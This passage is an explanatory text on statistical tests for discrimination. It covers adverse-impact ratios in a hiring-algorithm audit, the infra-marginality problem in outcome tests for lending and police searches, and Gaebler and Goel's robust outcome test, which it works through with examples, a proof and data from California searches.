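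If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, rounds the total to 40,000. In the paper, the 26% is a share of applications from Black applicants, but the summary describes it as a share of the applicants themselves. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 30.70%.

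Adverse impact by sex was rare, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one. The results were worse for Black women when sex and race were considered together. About 8% of positions had adverse impact against them, and those positions received 44% of Black women's applications.

These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it. An earlier outside study, which the company funded, confirmed that the seven models it inspected were trained with constraints against adverse impact. The gaps may have arisen because later applicants differed from the people in the training data.

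The main weakness in the data is missing information on race. About 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as a member of any of the four groups, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers did not try to guess anyone's race, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported theirs. They expect that this led them to undercount the affected positions and applicants. The totals probably are too low, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low if applicants who gave their race did better or worse than those who didn't.

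The study also has no success rates. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, or how well the models predict performance. Everyone faced the same cut-off of 0.5, but the score measures how closely a person's play resembles that of current employees. An audit for a double standard would need to establish whether the same score meant the same chance of success for Black and white applicants.

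### How pooling hides gaps

Stanford HAI illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If an auditor averages the results for the two types of job, the gaps cancel out. Pooling can also hide gaps that all disadvantage the same group, as in this invented example of a tool that screens for two jobs.

| Job | A: recommended | B: recommended | Impact ratio for A | Impact ratio for B |
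|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 200 (90%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Finance | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Group B fails the four-fifths rule for each job, but both groups pass when the two jobs are pooled. Group B has the higher selection rate in the pooled figures because most of its members applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends a far larger share of applicants.

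A third possibility is dilution, in which a minority of positions with large gaps is averaged with many that have small ones. Cancellation was probably not the main factor at pymetrics, since only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Even when the researchers combined positions only within broad occupational categories, such as management or sales, the ratios stayed above 0.8 for every group of applicants except Black and Asian applicants for architecture and engineering jobs.

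Federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors of hiring algorithms do the same. New York's rules allow much more pooling. The résumé example in those rules merges data that a vendor collected from several employers, and the department has confirmed in its published answers that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. A vendor with figures like those of pymetrics could therefore publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, and a company using one of the 82 affected models could post that ratio on its website.

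Splitting the data can also hide a disparity that arises between the parts, as in the city with two neighbourhoods. If an employer steered B's applicants towards a job with few openings, a comparison within each job would not reveal the steering. Separate tests make sense for pymetrics because different employers were hiring for different jobs, and applicants chose where to apply.

### A trigger for scrutiny

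Because the four-fifths rule errs in both directions, its defenders treat it as a way to decide whom to investigate. It suits that purpose because it needs very little information. An employer can calculate impact ratios as soon as it has screened the applicants, whereas evidence on job performance may take years and exists only for the people it hired. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an investigation can begin based on adverse impact alone, without proof that the rejected applicants were good enough for the job.

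Failing the rule does not prove that an employer broke the law, so the 82 positions are not proven violations. The researchers don't know how employers used the recommendations, or whether another algorithm would have met the same business need with smaller gaps, but an investigator can ask for that information. If someone challenged the example lender over its ratio of 0.67, the lender could show that every applicant it refused had only a 0.3 chance of repaying. The lender would spend some time and money responding, but the inquiry could correct the false alarm.

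This defence is weaker for decision makers who pass. The lender with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 has a ratio of 0.86, so a regulator that investigates only after a failure would never ask it to explain why it refused people from A and lent to equally reliable people from B. New York City has the opposite problem, since an employer there can publish a very low ratio without automatically triggering an investigation.

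## What does a gap in success rates show, and why can it mislead?

An outcome test would detect the double standard that the four-fifths rule did not. With thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B, 570 of the example lender's 700 borrowers from A repay (81.4%), compared with 380 of 600 from B (63.3%). The gap correctly suggests that A's applicants had to be better risks to get a loan. But even without a double standard, when the lender uses 0.5 for everyone, A's borrowers still repay more often (74.4% compared with 63.3%).

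### Becker's argument

Becker applied his theory of discrimination to mortgages in a *Business Week* column in 1993. For loans, the argument runs as follows:

1. The lender judges how likely each applicant is to repay and lends to those above a threshold.
2. A lender that discriminates against a group sets a higher threshold for its members.
3. The weakest borrower from that group is therefore a better risk than the weakest borrower from the other group.
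4. So the group's borrowers repay more often on average.

For a burden such as a police search, a lower success rate is what suggests a double standard against the group.

An auditor can use the outcome test without a list of everything the lender knew. If a loan officer noticed something that isn't in the file, it influenced who got a loan, and repayments already reflect it. The outcome test thus avoids the omitted-variable bias that affects benchmark tests.

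The weakest borrower from the disfavoured group must be a better risk than the weakest borrower from the other group, but it is a mistake to assume that the same is true of the two groups' borrowers as a whole.

### Average and marginal borrowers

Becker's reasoning concerns marginal cases, the people whose probability of success is right at the threshold for approval. Loan records rarely identify them, so an auditor can usually calculate only the average success rate of everyone who got a loan, including people the lender would have approved under almost any rule.

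Half of the example lender's marginal borrowers, who have a repayment probability of 0.5, repay in each group (100 of 200 from A and 150 of 300 from B). A test that used only these borrowers would correctly find no double standard. But they make up 22% of A's borrowers and 50% of B's, while borrowers with a probability of 0.9 make up 44% of A's and 17% of B's. A's average repayment rate is higher because a larger share of its borrowers are far above the threshold, which is known as the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, credit Ian Ayres with the first detailed discussion of it, in 2002.

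To see what the average depends on, let $f_g(r)$ be the density of success probabilities in group $g$, which describes how common each value is. The success rate is then

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=g) = \frac{\int_{t_g}^{1} r\, f_g(r)\, dr}{\int_{t_g}^{1} f_g(r)\, dr} = t_g + m_g.$$

The threshold $t_g$ appears only as the lower limit of the integrals, and everything else comes from the shape of the distribution all the way up to 1. The term $m_g$ is the average amount by which the people selected exceed the threshold. The gap in success rates between the groups is therefore

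$$(t_A - t_B) + (m_A - m_B),$$

and an outcome test treats the whole of it as a difference in thresholds. When the example lender uses 0.5 for everyone, the thresholds contribute nothing. A's borrowers exceed the threshold by 24.4 points on average and B's by 13.3, which accounts for the full 11-point gap.

The table applies the outcome test to the same applicants under four pairs of thresholds.

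| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | A: repaid | B: repaid | Higher threshold, by the outcome test | Higher threshold, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 74.4% | 63.3% | A | neither |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 81.4% | 63.3% | A | A |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 70.0% | 63.3% | A | B |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 74.4% | 76.7% | B | B |

In the third row, the lender accepts everyone from A and turns away 400 people from B who are just as likely to repay as the weakest borrowers from A, yet the test result suggests that A is the disfavoured group. In the last row, the test result points to the right group, but the repayment rates differ by only 2 points even though the thresholds differ by 20.

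Success rates can stay the same even when search thresholds change. Simoiu and colleagues imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will succeed in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, which looks like bias against Black drivers. But the success rates would be the same if the threshold were 2% for Black drivers and 40% for white drivers, or the other way round.

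A gap in success rates can mislead even when the two groups have the same base rate. Suppose that half the applicants in each group would repay a loan. The lender has good information about one group, whose applicants each have a repayment probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. It has poor information about the other, whose applicants each have a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. If the lender applies a threshold of 0.5 to everyone, it approves half of each group, and the repayment rates are 90% and 60%. Low and Pistaferri show a related problem in disability insurance, where an outcome test can miss a stricter standard for women even if male and female applicants are equally likely to be truly disabled.

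Differences of this kind can have ordinary causes. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent people who expect the police to discriminate against them may act as nervously as people with something to hide, which makes it harder for officers to tell the two apart. They address the problem by estimating both the distributions and the thresholds. Other researchers have tried to find conditions under which Becker's simple comparison works.

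### The dispute over mortgage defaults

Infra-marginality became a practical issue in the 1990s, in a dispute over American mortgages. In 1992, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that lenders were about 60% more likely to turn down Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants with similar credit characteristics. The economist John Yinger, in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, describes how Becker and other columnists argued that the researchers should have looked at defaults. Becker wrote that the default rate on minority loans from discriminatory banks "should be lower, not higher". Black borrowers defaulted more often, and several columnists took this as proof that lenders did not discriminate against them.

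Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, developed a more careful version. They studied nearly 220,000 mortgages from 1987 to 1989 that carried insurance from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency whose borrowers tend to be relatively high-risk. The researchers knew that group averages could mislead, so they compared borrowers with similar files. In simplified form, an applicant's creditworthiness in their model is

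$$C = W\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is what the analyst can see in the file and $\varepsilon$ is what only the lender sees. A lender that sets a higher minimum $C$ for Black applicants will screen out those with the lowest $\varepsilon$ at every level of $W$. The Black borrowers who remain should then default less often than white borrowers with the same file.

They found the reverse. Of the borrowers who took out loans in 1987, 9.0% of Black borrowers and 4.3% of white borrowers had defaulted by early 1993. Recorded differences between the groups explained about half of this gap, leaving roughly 2 percentage points unexplained. The files did not include credit histories, and the researchers estimated that this omission could have inflated the effect of being Black by as much as 40%, not enough to reverse it. They concluded that the results did not support a finding of widespread racial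 bias, but they listed several other possible explanations.

Some readers ignored the caveats. *Race and Default in Credit Markets*, the introduction to a 1996 exchange in the housing department's journal *Cityscape*, quotes a Federal Reserve Board member who took the study to show that blatant discrimination in credit had become very rare.

The critics in that exchange began with infra-marginality. George Galster argued that prejudice makes the marginal minority borrower better qualified than the marginal white borrower, but that nobody can tell how the averages compare without arbitrary assumptions about how creditworthiness varies within each group. Adjusting for the information in the file reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the analyst still compares averages over $\varepsilon$ and has to assume that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in both groups.

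The adjusted method is also a poor test if the lender's private information has little to do with default, as Stephen Ross pointed out. If the lender saw nothing useful beyond the recorded file, Black and white borrowers with the same file would default equally often, no matter how much stricter the lender was with Black applicants. Similarly, 70% of the example lender's borrowers with a repayment probability of 0.7 repay, whatever their group or the thresholds. The method therefore needs a file detailed enough to make the groups comparable but not so detailed that it includes everything the lender knew.

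Yinger's main objection concerned factors that even the lender can't see, such as whether a borrower has relatives who would help with missed payments. Suppose that applicants from A repay as often as their files suggest, while applicants from B repay 6 percentage points less often than theirs suggest because fewer of them have such relatives. The lender requires files that suggest a repayment probability of at least 0.70 from A and 0.74 from B. B's marginal borrowers then have a true repayment probability of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for A's, so they default more often even though the lender rejects some applicants from B with better files than some it accepts from A.

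In terms of $R$, this lender's threshold is lower for B, at 0.68 compared with 0.70, so whether the lender discriminates against B depends on whether statistical discrimination counts as discrimination. According to Cityscape, Berkovec and colleagues replied that it is not really discrimination, and their critics answered that it is illegal.

Yinger raised two other points that apply to any outcome test on loans. First, the data recorded foreclosures, and a lender that is less patient with Black borrowers will foreclose on more of them. The evidence for such impatience was weak. According to Cityscape, Brent Ambrose and Charles Capone found that lenders gave Black borrowers with FHA loans more time than white borrowers to resolve a default, although Yinger doubted that their analysis settled the question. Second, lenders care about how much they lose as well as how often borrowers default.

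In *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, Quigley (1996) concluded that the higher default rates were no evidence about discrimination. Brueckner (1996) agreed with the critics in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, but noted that Berkovec and colleagues had acknowledged the same points in their original paper. The housing department left its enforcement policy unchanged, as Berkovec and colleagues had recommended.

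Berkovec, Canner and colleagues later tried a different comparison in *Discrimination, Competition, And Loan Performance In Fha Mortgage Lending* (1998), reasoning that lenders can indulge a prejudice more easily where they have few competitors, whereas statistical discrimination should not depend on competition. They again found no significant evidence of prejudice.

People still make the simpler argument. *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact*, a commentary from the think tank R Street published about two decades after Becker's column, asserts that there is no problem if a group's default rate is equal to or higher than the other group's. But if the example lender used thresholds of 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, B would face the higher threshold even though 37% of its borrowers would default, compared with 30% of A's.

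### Drivers who respond to being searched

Average and marginal success rates would be equal if everyone the decision maker selected were exactly at the threshold. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, describe how this could happen on a highway. In their model, a driver gains $u$ from carrying drugs if no officer searches the car, and loses $j$ if one does. If officers search this type of driver with probability $\gamma$, the expected gain from carrying drugs is

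$$(1-\gamma)\,u - \gamma\, j,$$

which is zero when $\gamma = u/(u+j)$. An officer values a successful search at 1 and bears a cost $t$ for each search, so a search is worthwhile only if the chance of finding drugs is at least $t$. Prejudice means that an officer has a different $t$ for drivers of different races.

Suppose young men in rental cars carried drugs with a probability above $t$. Officers would search all of them, and carrying drugs would stop being worthwhile. If the probability were below $t$, officers would leave them alone, and more would start carrying drugs. In equilibrium, the probability is exactly $t$ for every type of driver of a given race. Then $m_g = 0$, the success rate equals the threshold, and unequal success rates reveal prejudice even if the analyst knows nothing about the drivers except their race.

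Search rates can still differ without prejudice. Drivers with $u = 1$ and $j = 4$ are indifferent about carrying drugs when officers search 20% of them. For drivers with $u = 2$ and $j = 3$, that rate is 40%. Officers would search the drivers with more to gain twice as often but find drugs in the same share of searches for both groups.

Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,582 searches by the Maryland State Police on Interstate 95 between 1995 and 1999. The police had to keep these records after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued them over racial profiling. Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches, although an earlier study for the ACLU had found that they made up only 18% of drivers on the road. Officers found drugs in 34% of their searches of Black drivers, 32% of their searches of white drivers and 11% of their searches of Hispanic drivers. The gap between Black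 and white drivers could easily have arisen by chance ($p = 0.33$). The researchers concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers but suggested prejudice against Hispanic drivers, who accounted for only 97 of the searches.

The ACLU's lawyers had interpreted similar figures differently. They told the court that police across Maryland found contraband on almost equal shares of the Black and white drivers they searched, 28.4% and 28.8%, and argued that searching so many Black drivers was therefore unnecessary. Knowles and colleagues found it ironic that the lawyers used equal success rates as evidence of racism, since in their model unprejudiced officers would produce equal rates.

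The Maryland finding depended on the choice of road. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, obtained records of the state police's searches elsewhere in Maryland, which made up about two-thirds of the total. The table shows the share of searches that found drugs.

| Searches | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Maryland, 1995–99 | 35.2% | 29.4% | 10.2% |
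| All Maryland, 1995–2006 | 38.0% | 27.9% | 8.3% |
| Interstate 95 only, 1995–2006 | 27.7% | 26.1% | 7.7% |
| Other roads, 1995–2006 | 40.8% | 29.3% | 9.5% |

On other roads, searches of Black drivers succeeded much less often than searches of white drivers, which in the model implies prejudice. Sanga suggests that the police may have changed their behaviour on the interstate because the lawsuit focused on it. Adjusting for location reduced the gap between Black and white drivers by only about a fifth. The model also predicts that if officers had the same search cost everywhere, searches of white drivers would succeed equally often on and off the interstate, but the rates in the table differ by 13 points.

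Other objections concern the equilibrium. Simoiu and colleagues note that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. It also has the implausible implication that, among drivers of the same race, nothing an officer can see helps predict who has drugs. Using New York frisk records, Jung and colleagues estimated that pedestrians' chances of carrying a weapon varied widely. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, allowed for drivers whom the police often fail to notice. Some of these drivers may carry drugs even if every officer who notices them searches them, so their probability of carrying drugs can stay above $t$. With this change, the same Maryland data were consistent with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in their favour.

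Persico and Todd (2008) defended the approach in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*. Some evidence from Texas also suggests that infra-marginality may be a minor problem in certain settings. In *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, Feigenberg and Miller found that highway troopers' search rates were unrelated to the share of their searches that found contraband. If troopers who search more people succeed just as often, their additional searches are probably about as productive as the average one. This reasoning does not assume that drivers behave strategically, but an auditor needs data on individual troopers to check whether it applies.

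The strategic model is also of little use for lending. An applicant with a 0.9 chance of repaying does not become less likely to repay because the bank approves everyone like them, so there is no reason to expect every borrower's chance of repaying to end up at the approval threshold.

### Comparing officers of different races

Infra-marginality arises when an auditor compares different groups of drivers. Within one group, raising the threshold can only lower the search rate and raise the success rate, whatever the distribution. In 2006, Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang used this fact to design a test that compares officers instead. They divided Florida Highway Patrol troopers and the drivers they stopped into white, Black and Hispanic groups, and calculated a search rate and a success rate for each of the nine combinations of trooper and driver group.

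Suppose that white officers search 5% of white drivers and 10% of Black drivers, while Black officers search 3% and 6%. White officers search both groups at higher rates, as they would if each set of officers used a single threshold for all drivers and the white officers' threshold was lower. Now suppose that Black officers instead search 7% of white drivers and 6% of Black drivers. They search white drivers at a higher rate than white officers do, but Black drivers at a lower rate. If officers of both races stop similar drivers, no pair of single thresholds can produce this pattern, so at least one set of officers must use different thresholds for white and Black drivers, though the test cannot show which set.

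The test also cannot detect a prejudice that all officers share. If white and Black officers both searched Black drivers once the chance of contraband reached 10%, but white drivers only once it reached 20%, the two groups of officers would have the same search rates and the test would show no prejudice.

Anwar and Fang found no evidence of prejudice in Florida. *Replicability and Pitfalls in the Interpretation of Resampled Data*, a later re-analysis, reached the same conclusion about prejudice but could not reproduce two of their nine success rates or much of the statistical support for their model. The economist Patrick Mason applied a different test to data from the same agency and found bias against Black men and Latino drivers among officers of every group. If Mason is right, the Florida officers shared a prejudice that Anwar and Fang's test would miss.

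## When do the two rates together reveal a double standard?

Anwar and Fang's comparison of officers requires a record of who made each decision, but Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test needs only each group's decision rate and success rate. For a benefit such as a loan, the test finds a double standard against a group only if its members get loans less often and those who get them repay more often. If one group gets loans more often and its borrowers also repay more often, the test is inconclusive. For a burden such as a police search, the test finds a double standard against a group if officers search its members more often and a smaller share of those searches succeed.

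A group that gets fewer loans but repays them more often may face a higher approval threshold, because each difference helps rule out the innocent explanation for the other. If the group got fewer loans because more of its applicants were bad risks, its borrowers should usually repay less often. If its borrowers repaid more often because more of its applicants were excellent risks, the group should usually get more loans. A higher threshold lowers the decision rate and raises the success rate, and Gaebler and Goel prove that, under certain assumptions, nothing else can do both.

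### The theorem

The theorem has five conditions. The auditor has to assume the first three and can check the last two against the data.

1. Within each group, the decision maker follows a threshold: a member of group $g$ gets the loan exactly when $R \ge t_g$, where $R$ is the true chance of repayment given everything the lender knows.
2. Both groups have some applicants in every part of the range between 0 and 1 (formally, $R$ has a positive density there).
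3. As $r$ rises, group B's share of the applicants with $R = r$ only rises or only falls. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property, or MLRP.
4. B has the lower decision rate, and it is above zero: $0 < \Pr(D=1 \mid G=B) < \Pr(D=1 \mid G=A)$.
5. B has the higher success rate: $\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=B) > \Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=A)$.

It follows that $t_B > t_A$, so B faces the higher threshold.

The name of the third condition comes from an equivalent way of writing it. If $p$ is B's share of all applicants and $f_g(r)$ is the density of success probabilities in group $g$, then

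$$\frac{\Pr(G=B \mid R=r)}{\Pr(G=A \mid R=r)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f_B(r)}{f_A(r)}.$$

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is the same at every $r$, so B's share rises or falls with $r$ exactly when the ratio of the two densities does. The relative size of the groups therefore doesn't affect whether the MLRP holds. It holds at the example lender because B's share of applicants only falls as the repayment probability rises, from 80% at 0.3 to 60% at 0.5, 40% at 0.7 and 20% at 0.9.

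### The proof

The proof shows that if B's threshold is no higher than A's, B cannot have both a lower decision rate and a higher success rate than A.

Under the MLRP, one group is the stronger, in the sense that its share of the applicants rises with success probability. If both groups faced the same threshold $t$, the stronger group would have at least as high a decision rate and at least as high a success rate:

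$$\Pr(R \ge t \mid \text{stronger}) \ge \Pr(R \ge t \mid \text{weaker}),$$

$$E[R \mid R \ge t,\ \text{stronger}] \ge E[R \mid R \ge t,\ \text{weaker}].$$

Here $E$ stands for an average, and the average of $R$ among the people selected is their success rate. Reweighting the weaker group's distribution by a ratio that rises with $r$ gives the stronger group's distribution. This shifts weight towards higher probabilities, both in the whole group and among those above $t$, so neither the decision rate nor the success rate can fall.

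The proof also uses the fact that lowering a group's threshold cannot reduce that group's decision rate or raise its success rate. There are then two cases.

If B is the stronger group, its decision rate would be at least as high as A's under A's threshold, and B's own threshold is no higher than that:

$$\Pr(R \ge t_B \mid B) \ge \Pr(R \ge t_A \mid B) \ge \Pr(R \ge t_A \mid A).$$

B's decision rate therefore cannot be the lower one.

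If B is the weaker group, its success rate would be no higher than A's under A's threshold, and lowering the threshold to $t_B$ cannot raise it:

$$E[R \mid R \ge t_B, B] \le E[R \mid R \ge t_A, B] \le E[R \mid R \ge t_A, A].$$

B's success rate therefore cannot be the higher one.

In both cases, one of the two gaps is impossible. An auditor who observes both gaps can therefore conclude that $t_B > t_A$ without knowing which group is stronger.

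### Decision makers without a sharp threshold

In a more general version of the theorem, Gaebler and Goel replace each group's threshold with a curve $d_g(r)$, the chance that a member of group $g$ with success probability $r$ gets the decision. The curves have to rise with $r$, and the decision maker has to be about equally sensitive to success probability in both groups. For example, the theorem covers curves of the form

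$$d_g(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda (t_g - r)}}$$

if $\lambda$ is the same for both groups. A small $\lambda$ means that decisions depend only weakly on $r$, and a very large one is close to a sharp threshold. If B has the lower decision rate and the higher success rate, then its members are never more likely to get the loan than members of A with the same success probability, and at some levels they are less likely.

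The requirement of equal sensitivity is not met in the New York frisk data. The curves for Black and Hispanic pedestrians cross, so neither group faces a lower standard throughout, and the theorem cannot be used to rank the two groups.

The general version drops the second condition, so it covers groups like the example lender's, whose applicants have only four possible probabilities. It also allows for many decision makers at once and for outcomes that are amounts, such as the profit on each loan. If the auditor has profit figures, using them as the outcome would answer Yinger's point that lenders care about how much they lose as well as how often borrowers default.

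### The test on the example lender

The table applies the test to the example lender's applicants under four pairs of thresholds.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | A: approved | B: approved | A: repaid | B: repaid | Robust outcome test | Higher threshold, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 90% | 30% | 74.4% | 76.7% | against B | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 74.4% | 63.3% | no verdict | neither |
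| 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 70.0% | 63.3% | no verdict | B |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 70% | 60% | 81.4% | 63.3% | no verdict | A |

When the lender raises B's threshold to 0.7, B's applicants get loans less often than A's and repay them more often, so the test correctly finds a double standard. When the lender uses 0.5 for everyone, B's applicants get loans less often but also repay them less often, so the test is inconclusive. In this second case, the plain outcome test wrongly indicated discrimination against A.

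In the third row, the lender holds B to a higher standard, but the test does not detect it. A's applicants are so much stronger that A's borrowers repay more often even though the lender accepts every applicant from A. An auditor would see the same pattern as in the second row, so an inconclusive result is not evidence that the lender used a single threshold. In the mortgage dispute of the 1990s, Black applicants got fewer loans and Black borrowers defaulted more often, so the test would not have supported either side.

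The robust test is more cautious, so it misses some double standards. In the fourth row, the plain outcome test correctly identifies A as the disfavoured group, but the robust test is inconclusive because A still gets more loans. With four levels of repayment probability, the lender could set different thresholds for the two groups in 12 ways. The plain outcome test would identify the right group in 11 of them, but it would also wrongly flag three of the four possible lenders that use the same threshold for both groups. The robust test would identify the right group in nine and never flag a lender wrongly.

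Either gap could also arise by chance. Gaebler and Goel suggest testing each gap in the direction that the finding requires and relying on the larger of the two p-values. In the first row, the 60-point gap in approvals is far too large to be due to chance, but the repayment gap is only 2.2 points. With 900 loans to A and 300 to B, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.8 points, so the p-value is 0.22. A lender with 1,000 applicants from each group could therefore set B's threshold 20 points higher and usually avoid a statistically significant finding. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the p-value would fall below 0.01.

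### When the MLRP fails

The test can wrongly indicate a double standard by a fair lender if the MLRP does not hold. Suppose that every applicant from group C has a 0.6 chance of repaying, while half of group D's applicants have a chance of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The lender applies a threshold of 0.5 to everyone. It approves all of C, and 60% of C's borrowers repay. It approves half of D, and 90% of D's borrowers repay. D has the lower decision rate and the higher success rate, so the test wrongly indicates a double standard against D. The MLRP fails here because, as the chance of repaying rises, D's share of the applicants falls from 100% at 0.1 to zero at 0.6 and then returns to 100% at 0.9.

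In this example, the lender can tell good risks from bad ones in D but not in C. Gaebler and Goel give a less extreme example with smooth, overlapping distributions. Under a single threshold of 50%, the lender approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and their repayment rates are 62% and 67%, respectively. The group with the lower approval rate again has the more spread-out distribution.

The test can fail when one group is stronger only in a looser sense. If half of C's applicants had a repayment probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6, C would have at least as many applicants as D above any threshold. The lender would still approve all of C and half of D, with repayment rates of 75% and 90%, and the test would wrongly indicate a double standard against D.

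Group totals cannot show whether the MLRP holds. In the first row of the table above, the lender approved 30% of B, and 76.7% of those borrowers repaid, because B's threshold was 0.7. Suppose that B's 300 applicants at 0.5 had a repayment probability of 0.3 instead, and that the lender used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. It would approve the same 300 applicants from B, and none of the auditor's figures would change. Only an assumption about the distributions can rule out this single-threshold explanation. The assumption is fairly mild here, because a group would rarely have many applicants at 0.3 and 0.7 but none at 0.5. A difference in how much the lender knows about each group is a more plausible explanation.

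Gaebler and Goel suggest that a failure of the MLRP might itself raise suspicion. Lenders who practised redlining ignored evidence of individual creditworthiness. When a decision maker ignores individual evidence for one group, that group's success probabilities cluster together.

### Checks in four kinds of decision

To test whether the MLRP is realistic, Gaebler and Goel estimated individual probabilities in four datasets with detailed records. The last column of the table gives the chance that the model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Random guessing would give 50%.

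| Decision | Estimated outcome | People | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans from an online platform | Default | 130,000 applicants, 2021 | 73% |
| Bail in Broward County, Florida | Rearrest within two years | About 11,000 defendants, 2013–14 | 68% |
| Police frisks in New York | Possession of a weapon | 1.1 million stops, 2011–12 | 79% |
| Law school admission | Passing the bar exam | About 23,000 students who entered in 1991 | 79% |

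They divided the people in each dataset into ten bands by estimated probability and calculated the mix of Black and white people in each band, then did the same for Hispanic and white people. In all eight comparisons, one group's share generally rose or generally fell across the bands, with some exceptions, so the MLRP held approximately.

This is encouraging, but the checks have gaps. The loan and frisk models were trained on people who got a loan or were frisked, so their estimates for everyone else may be off. The law students had all been admitted, so they may not resemble the full pool of applicants. The estimates also use only recorded information. A judge or police officer who sees more can separate good risks from bad ones more precisely, and if the extra information is more useful for one group, the true distributions could violate the MLRP even though the estimated ones satisfy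 it.

Gaebler and Goel then used simulations to see how much the exceptions matter. For each dataset, they took the estimated distributions for Black and white people, tried thresholds at every percentile for each group, and calculated the resulting decision rates and success rates. When the robust test was conclusive, it almost always identified the right group, and when the thresholds were equal, it was almost always inconclusive. The plain outcome test often found discrimination where there was none, or against the group the decision maker favoured.

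The results were similar for decision makers without a sharp threshold. When such a decision maker responded only weakly to risk and the groups had very different base rates (the share of the whole group for whom the decision would succeed), the plain outcome test gave essentially the same result whatever the actual standards were.

A large difference in base rates also makes the robust test less useful. In the law school data, where the differences were especially large, the test was inconclusive for a wide range of unequal thresholds. Suppose, for example, that the density of repayment probabilities is $2r$ in group A and $2(1-r)$ in group B, which gives base rates of 67% and 33% and satisfies the MLRP. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 for A approves 75% of A's applicants, and 77.8% of those borrowers repay. If B's threshold is $t$, the lender approves $(1-t)^2$ of B's applicants, and $(1+2t)/3$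 of those borrowers repay. The test finds a double standard against B only if $t$ is above 0.67, and against A only if $t$ is below 0.13. It is inconclusive for any threshold in between. If the two groups had identical distributions, the test would detect any difference in thresholds, given enough data.

### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to police searches in California in 2022. They started with more than 4.5 million stops by 536 agencies. They removed consensual encounters, stops in schools, and stops of people who officers knew were on probation or parole or had an outstanding arrest warrant. They then kept the agencies with at least 1,000 stops each of Black, Hispanic and white people, which left 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies.

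For each agency, the test compares racial groups by the share of stopped people whom officers searched and the share of searches that found contraband. In 33 of the 56 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people but found contraband less often, which indicates under this test that officers required less evidence to search Black people than they required for white people. The result was the same for Hispanic people in 32 agencies. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive.

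The plain outcome test gave different results. In about a third of the agencies, searches of white people succeeded less often than searches of Black people. Under the plain test, this means that officers searched white people on less evidence. Gaebler and Goel note that this conflicts with most other research on police discrimination, and take it as a sign that the plain test is unreliable. The theorem is a better reason to prefer the robust test, since judging a test by whether it gives the expected answer is somewhat circular. In most of those agencies, officers also searched Black people more often. That would happen under a single threshold if Black people who were stopped were more likely to have contraband, but it could also happen if the threshold were lower for Black people.

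The count of 33 depends only on the direction of the two gaps, so some of the individual results could be due to chance. An agency that stopped 1,000 people from one group and searched 15% of them made 150 searches, and chance would typically move a 27% success rate by three or four points. The overall pattern is much harder to attribute to chance. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, the two gaps together would suggest a double standard against Black people at about 14 agencies and against white people at another 14. They suggested one against Black people at 33 agencies and against white people at hardly any.

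The MLRP is an assumption here because California's records lack the details needed to check it. The closest evidence is the New York frisk data, which cover pedestrians, while most of the California stops involved vehicles. Among the people police stopped in New York, white people were the most likely to be carrying a weapon. Gaebler and Goel think that white people stopped in California were probably the least likely to have contraband. The MLRP can hold whichever group is more likely to be carrying something police are looking for, but this difference makes the New York data less reliable evidence about California.

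The test also picks up differences in policing between neighbourhoods, because it does not adjust for location. In the earlier example of a city with two neighbourhoods, officers search B's drivers more often, and they find contraband in 22.7% of searches of A's drivers and 19.5% of searches of B's drivers. The robust test therefore correctly finds that, across the city as a whole, officers search B's drivers on less evidence, but it does not show that any individual officer treats the two groups differently.

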